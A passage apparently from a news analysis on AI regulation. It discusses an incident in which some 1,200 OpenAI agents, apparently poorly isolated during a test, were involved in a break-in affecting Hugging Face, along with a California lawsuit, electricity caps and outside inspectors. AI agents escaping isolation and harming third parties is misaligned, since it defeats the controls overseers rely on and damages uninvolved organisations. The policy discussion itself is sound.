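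OpenAI took precautions after the damage was done, and the September incident happened after the company had announced that it would tighten its rules. Defenders of self-regulation can still fairly point out that it acted within weeks, which few legislatures could have done. Before the break-in, OpenAI had judged for itself whether its agents were isolated, and Hugging Face had no say. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, other developers will have a financial reason to check more carefully, although a lawsuit still needs a victim who survives to bring it and a company that can afford to pay.

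A limit on electricity would hardly have helped. Even if each of the 1,200 agents had needed a full kilowatt, together they would have drawn 1.2 megawatts, about a twentieth of the level at which Conneaut's voters would ban a data centre. A cap on training might have delayed the model behind the agents. A more direct remedy would have been an inspector from outside the company with the power to stop the test until the isolation worked.
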